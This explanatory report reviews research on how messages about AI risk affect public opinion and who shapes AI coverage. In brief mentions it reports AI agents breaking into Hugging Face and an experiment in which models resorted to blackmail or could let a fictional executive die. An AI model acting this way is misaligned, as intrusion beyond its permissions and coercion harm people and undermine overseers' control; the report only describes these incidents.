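Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether people's views change when they read that AI could wipe out humanity, damage the environment or save energy. They have rarely tested whether the source of the message matters.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

People who campaign against AI's immediate harms often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in 2023 that it diverts money and legislators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested one part of it, the effect on public concern, in three experiments with 10,800 participants.

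The experiments ran between February and June 2024. Studies 1 and 3 recruited Americans, while half the participants in Study 2 were British. People saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three sets would have the same style.

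Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each effect. In Study 2, they rated how likely each effect was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3, they gave all three ratings.

The extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but most of them rose slightly:

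| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 was clearly too large to be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data. With that many tests, about three would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results accordingly. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 had a P value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

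Study 3 gives stronger evidence about distraction than that near miss, which would be a good reason to worry on its own. Study 3 was larger, and its participants rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas those in Study 2 rated one picked at random. It found a rise of 0.11. Judging from its published P value, the margin of error was about 0.29 either way, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. A fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with that range, but a small fall is still possible. The British participants in Study 2 may also have reacted differently.

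Rating scales also let people raise their rating for extinction without lowering the one for bias, whereas space in the news is limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on the ratings.

The critics' argument is mostly about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps: talk of existential risk brings more hype and investment to AI, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. All of this could happen without the public becoming less worried about bias. The paper gives reasons to doubt each step. For example, more investment could pay for work on current problems. And companies still have to respond to those problems in public, as Google did in 2024 when it suspended Gemini's image generator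 over historically inaccurate pictures.

To test these claims, researchers would have to track legislators' time, news space and grants, and see whether immediate harms get less of them when extinction gets more attention. Individual cases give mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss, even though it came months after the statement on extinction. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to catastrophe.

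Experiments that show people five headlines in one sitting also can't measure the effect of years of coverage. Iyengar and colleagues ran their television experiments over several days, but nobody seems to have done the same with coverage of AI.

### An hour with a campaigner

People who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 heard much more than five headlines. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised common objections. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

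In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event, asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

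The median's jump from 50% to 70% is partly a result of the survey's design. People chose from seven ranges, and the median is the midpoint of the range the middle person chose. That range went from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average estimate rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

How much people moved depended on how much they already knew about the arguments:

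| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The −4 for experts comes from two people who each moved by about 20 points, so it could easily be chance. The pattern among everyone else is stronger evidence. All the groups started with similar estimates, but afterwards people who had known less about the subject tended to give higher ones.

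The study had no control group. That matters less than it would for a national poll, since little else could have changed the audience's minds in an hour. But people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience members had also chosen to attend, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, were the two people on stage. They acknowledge most of these problems, and they published the small average change alongside the large median one.

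#### Learning or persuasion?

Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as "belief updates", partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a successful advertisement can have the same effect, whether or not its claims are true. The four measures of understanding are a better way to tell learning from persuasion.

The survey asked no factual questions, so it can't show whether people knew more when they left. It also can't show whether their expectations became more accurate, since nobody knows the true probability of extinction. The audience started with higher estimates than AI researchers and moved further from them. Researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The comparison is rough because the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded. The researchers' estimates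 could also be wrong.

The results look worse on awareness of expert uncertainty. The audience's average confidence in their own estimates of extinction risk rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise, 0.80, among people who had heard only a little about the subject before. An hour is enough time to learn that experts disagree enormously about extinction, which ought to make most newcomers less sure of their estimates. On the fourth measure, the share agreeing that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but no question covered what governments should do or why it would help.

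Newcomers should change their views more than experts whether they are learning from arguments that are new to them or are just easier to persuade. One way to tell which would be to have an equally skilled sceptic speak to a similar audience. If newcomers left that talk much less worried than those at the first talk, the choice of speaker would explain most of the change. If newcomers left both talks with similar views, the change would look more like learning.

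Under the economic models, a careful listener who knows from the book's title what Soares will argue should expect a good case for danger, so hearing one shouldn't change her estimate much. A weak case should lower it. Over many such talks, careful listeners' estimates should therefore rise about as much as they fall. At this talk, 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The arguments may have been better than people expected, or many listeners may not have allowed for hearing mainly one side.

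Noah Wilson reported a small pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. This is weaker evidence than the Harvard survey because it relies on people's own reports of how their views had changed. Someone who was already worried may say "more concerned" to show that they found the material convincing.

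#### Experts who barely moved

Ten self-described experts at Harvard are too few to show how experts react. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned short texts: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on technological dangers by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner or, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk.

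The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and no text clearly did better than the others. Field thinks this may be because experts already hold settled views of AI, either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't.

But only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text. A study this small would probably have missed an effect the size of the one Hoes and Gilardi found. So the study is good evidence that a five-minute text doesn't transform experts' views, but it can't show that experts are harder to persuade than the public.

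Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less concerned, and he suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of their scepticism. His own experiment offers little support for this, since reading about the subject barely changed participants' views. Concern may instead have led some experts to read more about safety. The self-described experts at the Harvard talk, who had heard the arguments many times, were the only group whose average estimate fell.

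### Choosing messages for their appeal

Advocacy groups also test messages, usually to find out which ones will get people to act. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, whose five-country survey had found AI low on people's list of problems, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

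Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst scaling to find out which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method avoids the problem that some people rate everything highly.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times. If people had picked one as best 1,400 times and as worst 700 times, it would score (1,400 − 700)/3,500, or 0.2.

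Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero however good or bad the messages are. Even if all 18 were compelling, one would still come last. The method also doesn't measure belief, since people can find a message compelling without changing their minds, and a false message can score higher than a true one.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall, and most demographic groups ranked it last or second to last. Mental health also scored badly, mainly because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower a whole theme's score, so the consistently low rankings for existential risk are more convincing than its exact score.

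Even the winning theme may not get people to act. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about losing their jobs but rarely thought of it as a political problem. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why talk of extinction fails to mobilise people. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. The Harvard audience didn't seem to avoid the subject, though its members had chosen to spend an evening on it. Both results can be right, because a person can come to believe that extinction is likely and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs than one about extinction.

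#### Using rare tragedies

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with harms people can picture, and they point to the strong public response to suicides linked to chatbots, including those of teenagers. They explain that such cases are effective because people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). Widely reported deaths can therefore seem more common than they are. They still consider vivid cases useful for raising AI's importance as an issue, "regardless of how common they may be".

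A single death can be reason enough to demand safer chatbots, and describing a real one is not dishonest. But campaigners who follow this advice know that some of their audience will get a false idea of how often such deaths happen. They could reduce the problem by saying how many cases are known.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about these harms will lead to safety tests, outside audits and liability laws, which would also help against catastrophic risks. People might then support an audit because of a child's death, while the campaign wants it mainly to prevent a disaster those supporters have never considered. The researchers want campaigners to openly connect these harms to catastrophic risks. They also warn that the effort could get no further than parental controls.

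#### Replacing a warning with an event

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that messaging can make catastrophic risks more convincing. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they're hearing. In July 2026 Engagious played its groups a script saying that listeners should worry because AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

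For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

That may be true, but the new script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. Because several things changed at once and people weren't randomly assigned, the test can't show which change mattered. Engagious also doesn't say how many people took part.

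More surprisingly, participants in the first round supported six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners can win support for these rules without convincing people that AI might kill them, and support for the rules is poor evidence that people have accepted the argument about extinction.

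### Does it matter who sends the message?

According to the economic models, a careful audience should weigh the same claim differently depending on what its source has to gain. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same text and changing only the named source.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether messages about AI's environmental effects change people's views. Of the 2,142 Americans in the study, some read that AI saves energy and helps monitor the environment, others read that it uses huge amounts of electricity, and a control group read nothing. The text came either from a scientist or from a journalist reporting scientists' findings. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

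| Change compared with the control group | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Text on environmental benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Text on environmental costs | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the messages had a large effect, but the messenger made almost no difference. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger clearly mattered for only one, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge. They note that an earlier study of household heating choices compared four kinds of messenger and also found that the messenger had no effect.

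We can't learn much about developers or advocacy groups from these results. A scientist and a journalist reporting on scientists are both fairly neutral sources, and neither obviously profits if the reader believes them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared sources that differ more. Its 1,601 participants read a message about a policy, such as geoengineering, and were told that an AI model wrote it, that a policy expert wrote it, or were told nothing about who wrote it. The AI label didn't make the message less persuasive. The researchers chose subjects on which people were likely to have weak opinions, as many do on AI policy, but they didn't test a source with a financial interest in persuading readers.

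No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning about frontier AI and randomly attributed it to a developer, an advocacy group or an independent scientist. The result would be hard to predict. People might trust a developer's warning more, because it seems to go against the company's interests, or less, because they see it as marketing. They might also ignore the source, in which case the widespread distrust of AI companies found in surveys would do little to protect people from misleading claims.

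Such an experiment wouldn't need an unusually large sample. Suppose a scientist's warning raises concern by 0.25 points on a five-point scale and the same warning from a company raises it by half as much. If answers vary about as much as they did in Field's survey, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would take 4,500 people, fewer than the 4,800 Hoes and Gilardi recruited for Study 3.

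Brodeur and colleagues also measured how informed people felt about AI and the environment. All four versions of the text made people feel less informed, by about four or five points on a 100-point scale, perhaps because they realised that the subject was more complicated than they had thought. If so, a short text may have made its readers more aware of uncertainty than the Harvard talk made its audience, although the readers' opinions still moved a long way in whichever direction the text pointed.

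### Arguments for faster AI

Arguments against regulation have had less testing, at least in public. The energy experiment is an exception, and it shows that favourable messages can change attitudes beyond their subject. The positive text was mostly about efficient buildings, but it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. It also lowered support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies, though the drop could be due to chance. The negative text raised that support by 5.4 points on a 200-point scale, a much smaller effect than it had on beliefs about the environment.

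*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the public relations firm Teneo, looked at how the technology industry could win over the British public. Only one of the pro-AI arguments it tested measurably changed opinion, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%. Luck probably contributed to this 11-point gain, since it was the best result of several, so the argument needs a second test on new people. Engagious had no more success with its "techno-optimistic" script. Its groups didn't believe many of the promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

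Companies also often argue that strict rules would let China win. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people whether they wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after raising the threat of China leading in AI. The second time, 33% said yes, apparently 14 points more than the first. No group answered the question twice without hearing about China, so some of the rise could come from being asked again in a survey that had made its subject clear.

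Even then, two-thirds didn't choose the fastest option. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* similarly found in April 2026 that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Neither poll can show how much the argument about China changes people's minds. To measure that, researchers would have to present the argument to a random half of their participants.

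The argument may also not move people toward the policies companies want. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that US rules would not restrain China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

### Hearing both sides

An experiment that shows people only one side will probably overstate how much a claim changes opinion, because opponents can reply. Kestin put objections to Soares at Harvard, but Soares could answer each one, so it wasn't a debate between equals.

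The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation put arguments about AI regulation to 1,202 Americans in summer 2025. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. The researchers still concluded that people were warier of unconstrained AI than of government regulation.

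So people can find an argument convincing without adopting its conclusion. This limits message tests like Seismic's, which measure how compelling a message is without a counterargument. The Maryland survey has a different limit. It had no randomly assigned groups that heard only one side, so it can't show how much a reply weakens the original message.

No experiment on frontier AI appears to have compared the effects of hearing a developer's case alone, an advocacy group's case alone, and both together, so it is unknown whether framing effects disappear when people hear both sides.

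### How long do the effects last?

None of the experiments on AI messages described here surveyed participants again weeks later. The best available evidence on how long such effects might last comes from research on AI persuasion about other political subjects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot in conversations meant to change their minds. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer. After five to ten months, about 14% of the AI persuaders' effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

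If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded at the same rate, the rise of 0.28 would shrink to about 0.1 after a month and 0.04 by the end of the year. The effect might fade faster, since reading five headlines takes less effort than having a conversation. Repeated coverage could renew the effect each time, or people could get used to the coverage and stop reacting.

If it faded at the same rate, the average rise of about six points at Harvard would fall below one point by the following winter. The effect of a talk that gives people new arguments could last longer, especially if they go on to read about the subject. Kestin and Soares probably can't find out, because they kept their surveys anonymous and can't contact the same people again.

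## News, creators and advertising: whose account reaches people

Outside experiments, journalists decide whom to quote, and developers and advocacy groups can pay to reach people directly.

### Counting voices in the news

Researchers use content analysis to study whose views appear in the news, classifying what articles contain and counting the results. They choose a sample, such as every article in certain newspapers that mentions "artificial intelligence", and write a set of classification rules called a coding scheme. Several people then apply the scheme to some of the same articles, because the counts are unreliable if coders often disagree.

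*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) studied AI coverage in one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US. Of the 2,594 articles found from November 2020 to November 2022, 1,588 interpreted AI in some way rather than mentioning it in passing. Eleven coders recorded each interpretation, or frame, and who put it forward.

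In a test on 110 articles, the coders' agreement scored 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. If coders have ten options, two who guess will agree 10% of the time, so a score of 0.70 means they agreed about 73% of the time. These scores are high enough to show broad patterns, but not differences of a few points.

Zai and colleagues also ran software on the coverage, and it gave a very different picture of who was speaking:

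| Share of voices | Coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The software counted named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence. It would count a minister who opened a data centre even if she expressed no view of AI, but would usually miss a reporter who explained AI in his own words, because reporters rarely name themselves. The coders' figures are therefore better evidence of who interprets AI for readers. The two methods also gave different results on tone. The coders found mostly favourable views of AI's usefulness and economic effects, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones.

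Even a perfect count measures only what newspapers printed, not who read an article or whether it changed their minds. Quotations also count the same whether the reporter accepts or rebuts them. A count can't establish what the right share would be either, since an article about a new phone, for example, will naturally quote the company that makes it.

### Who gets quoted

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, looked at eight months of AI coverage in six UK outlets, several years before ChatGPT. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, about six times as many as from government. Academics made up around 17%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*

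Even this much-cited result has been reported inconsistently. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gave the 33% as a share of articles. Nielsen, who co-wrote the study, gives it in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* as a share of the people and organisations that the articles used as sources.

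Two counts from early 2024 found an even larger role for business. *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024) identified 1,025 sources in 777 articles from five Indonesian news sites. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) did a similar count for the *New York Times*.

| Study | What it counted | Industry | Academia | Government | Civil society |
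|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues, UK | Sources | 33% | 17% | 5–6% | – |
| Zai and colleagues, four countries | Frames from speakers other than journalists | 36% | 31% | 9% | 17–25% |
| Tuasikal, Indonesia | Sources | 56% | 13% | 16% | – |
| Barakat, *New York Times* | People quoted | 67% | – | – | – |

The second row leaves out journalists to bring it closer to the others, and its "civil society" category includes experts who aren't scientists. The rows still aren't strictly comparable, because one company executive might count as one source but supply three frames. Business came first in every study, though scientists were close behind in the four-country study.

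The *New York Times* figure is the least reliable, since Barakat gives neither the number of articles nor a measure of agreement between coders. She also works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology and is critical of the industry's power. Her examples are still useful because they show how the newspaper described its sources, which a count would miss. The *Times* called people from technology companies "AI experts", but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". In one article, unnamed "civil society groups and academics" warned about job losses and disinformation, but readers learned little about what those groups proposed. Only 3.5% of the people the *Times* mentioned came from civil society organisations.

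These counts all end in June 2024 or earlier, so they can't show whom reporters relied on when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or when Anthropic employees began to issue warnings.

### Which dangers make the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied what harms the press says AI can cause. They collected 31,252 online articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that described effects of AI, summarise the harmful effects and sort them into seven categories of risk.

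The model sorted the harms well, scoring 0.90, where 1 is perfect, on 300 that the researchers had also classified by hand. It was worse at picking the articles, scoring 0.82. The researchers found an effect of AI in 77% of 300 randomly chosen articles, but the model found one in only 67% of the whole collection, so it probably missed some.

GPT-4o reported at least one harm in 12,385 articles, or about 40% of the collection. The table shows how many of those articles covered each of the three most common kinds:

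| Country | Jobs, inequality and environment | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

South African coverage of AI's dangers is most often about the economy or the environment, while Australian coverage is most often about fraud, hacking or disinformation. Allaham and colleagues suggest that apartheid's legacy and conflict in the Middle East could explain why the press in South Africa and Israel paid attention to discrimination, but they didn't test this. In every country studied, the press paid least attention to people relying too much on AI or losing control of their own decisions.

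Within the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. In right-wing outlets, 43% of articles covered misuse and 36% covered discrimination, compared with 36% and 25% in left-wing outlets. The same category often contained opposite complaints, so two Americans who tell a pollster they worry about biased AI could have different problems in mind. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots that favoured liberal newspapers and an image generator that portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about lending software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about the arrest of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had wrongly identified.

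Allaham and colleagues could only use articles that were free to read, and right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American ones. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), many other studies cover only American or British news and rely heavily on paywalled quality newspapers, which much of the public doesn't read.

### Promises or alarm?

Media researchers often criticise journalists for repeating the industry's promises, while computer scientists often say they are obsessed with killer robots. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, called the coverage "sensationalised crap".

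Nielsen thinks the researchers are closer to the truth. He cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, which found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and emphasized economics, and a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established news outlets. But he acknowledges that most of this research predates the chatbot boom. An early study of British headlines from the chatbot period found that they alternated between presenting AI as a solution to society's problems and as an imminent danger.

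Business news seems to have stayed favourable to AI. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classified 498 articles by hand and found that 47% were positive and 32% neutral. All the articles were about AI in Danish companies, a subject that favours success stories, so they are weak evidence of how Danish newspapers cover the risk of human extinction from AI.

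The complaint about promises therefore holds best for news about companies and products, and for the years before ChatGPT. The complaint about alarm has more support in some headlines since then, and in some right-wing American outlets, where Allaham and colleagues found articles about AI "annihilat[ing] humankind". Left-wing outlets tended to cover more mundane safety failures, such as guardrails that users could easily break. These examples don't show how common such articles were.

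Both complaints can be true of the same article. A reporter who quotes an executive warning that his next model could be catastrophic has used an industry source, repeated a claim about the product's power and alarmed the reader. Counting sources and tone separately would not reveal this overlap. Zai and colleagues did link speakers to positions, and found that business people and politicians were the most euphoric, while citizens, campaigners and other non-scientific experts were more often apocalyptic. Their sample ended two weeks before ChatGPT came out, and some of the gloomiest forecasts have since come from people who work for developers.

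### Reporters' time and access

Brennen, who led the 2018 British study, pointed out that news outlets had been cutting their specialist science and technology reporting. Meanwhile, developers have been hiring communications staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's communications team had tripled over several years to about 80 people, and that the company was offering up to $400,000 a year for one senior post. A general reporter with an afternoon to write about a new model has good reason to accept help from such a team, and this help is the information subsidy that Gandy described.

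A source can also give one outlet a story before anyone else. In February 2026 Axios ran an exclusive report, *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), on Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future. Axios noted that the supporters weren't donating money and that advocacy groups often use email lists as proof of popular support. But its only account of where the list came from was the group's own phrase, "online petitions and digital outreach".

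Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found from Google and Meta advertising data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up. If all its supporters came through the advertisements, each cost little more than a dollar. The group didn't answer Transformer's questions. In August the group again gave Axios an announcement first, this time of a campaign for data centres.

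#### Money from developers

Many publishers now do business with the AI companies they cover. OpenAI's deal to use News Corp's journalism was reportedly worth $250 million over five years, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. FT Strategies lists OpenAI partnerships with the Associated Press, *Time*, Politico, the *Washington Post*, the *Guardian* and Axios. Digiday reported that Meta signed deals with seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN and Fox News.

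Developers also give newsrooms grants. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which funded 13 non-profit newsrooms, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024). It renewed the commitment in 2026, according to the headline of Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft also funded a programme that gave five metropolitan news organisations $500,000 each to employ an AI fellow for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). These grants pay for tools and business projects rather than articles about AI. OpenAI also supports programmes that train future reporters at two American journalism schools, according to its *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms*.

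None of this shows that money from developers has changed a story. Many publishers are suing developers, and Columbia Journalism Review notes that some sue one AI company while signing with another. The *New York Times* was suing OpenAI in early 2024, and Barakat found that two-thirds of the people it quoted in those months worked in the technology industry. Reporters evidently rely on industry sources even when their employer is suing an AI company. To detect an influence, researchers could compare how coverage changed after a deal with how it changed over the same months at publishers that didn't sign.

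Readers should at least know about these ties, but disclosure is patchy. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) covers AI safety groups and quotes an OpenAI executive. It mentions the *Washington Post*'s partnership with OpenAI, but not that the *Inquirer* was one of the five organisations in the grant programme funded by OpenAI and Microsoft.

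#### Money from advocates

Donors who worry about AI risk also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of fellows who spend several months reporting on AI at established news organisations. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the center's funders have included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risks, and Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

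One Tarbell fellow wrote an NBC News story about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, but not about the reporting itself. NBC then added a disclosure. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it chooses them for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

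A donor can affect the news without editing it, by paying for more reporters on one subject. Tarbell's fellowships come closer to this than OpenAI's grants do, because the fellows write about AI. Transformer is a Tarbell project, so its exposé of Build American AI's mailing list came from a publication whose backers include that group's opponents. Readers don't have to rely on Transformer's independence here, because the exposé's figures came from Google and Meta.

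### Paying creators

Until recently, wealthy donors who worried about AI mostly paid to persuade elite institutions. AI safety groups now also pay video creators. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator had 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a popular science programme, which had 1.8 million views.

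The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 creators' projects by spring 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including one who had previously made videos about romance novels. It required 60% of their output to cover AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

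Technology companies pay creators too, mainly to promote products. Google and Microsoft have offered some of them $400,000 to $600,000 for campaigns lasting several months, according to *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). At the top rate, one creator would cost as much as six months of the Future of Life Institute's programme. Some creators have refused, including one who said he couldn't support something that would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

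These promotions usually show an AI tool doing everyday work. They are rarely about policy, but they can still shape what people think AI is. Someone who watches an influencer plan a holiday with Microsoft's Copilot learns something true about the product, but not what it might do without safeguards.

#### Reach and content

Money can buy reach, by putting a message in front of more people, or content that wouldn't otherwise exist. ControlAI's *SciShow* sponsorship mostly bought reach, since the programme already had a large audience. The Future of Life Institute's grants mostly buy content. Microsoft did something in between when it filmed videos with Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers on Instagram and TikTok. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the videos appeared on Copilot's own TikTok account, which had only 176,000 followers. For those videos, Microsoft was paying more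 for his face and manner than for his audience.

Viewers find it harder to account for a funder's influence when the money pays for content, because part of that influence is over what gets made at all. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* was prioritizing proposals about the industry's race to replace people, escalating harms and loss of control over AI. Creators who think those dangers are exaggerated have little reason to apply, so the audience will see more of one side even if every grant recipient believes what they say.

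Creators don't always share their sponsors' views. Hank Green, the *SciShow* star who worked with ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions.

The institute requires creators to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform. This is better than no disclosure, but it may not make viewers much more sceptical. In the experiments on AI's environmental effects and on AI-written policy messages, changing the named source made little difference to how much people's views shifted.

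Creators also have to compete for attention, whoever pays them. Drew Spartz runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, and his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment initially flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, presumably from the related test in which models could let a fictional executive die. He says the video then got 10 million views. It reached the largest known audience for the experiment, with a more frightening word in its title than the BBC had used.

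### Advertising and film

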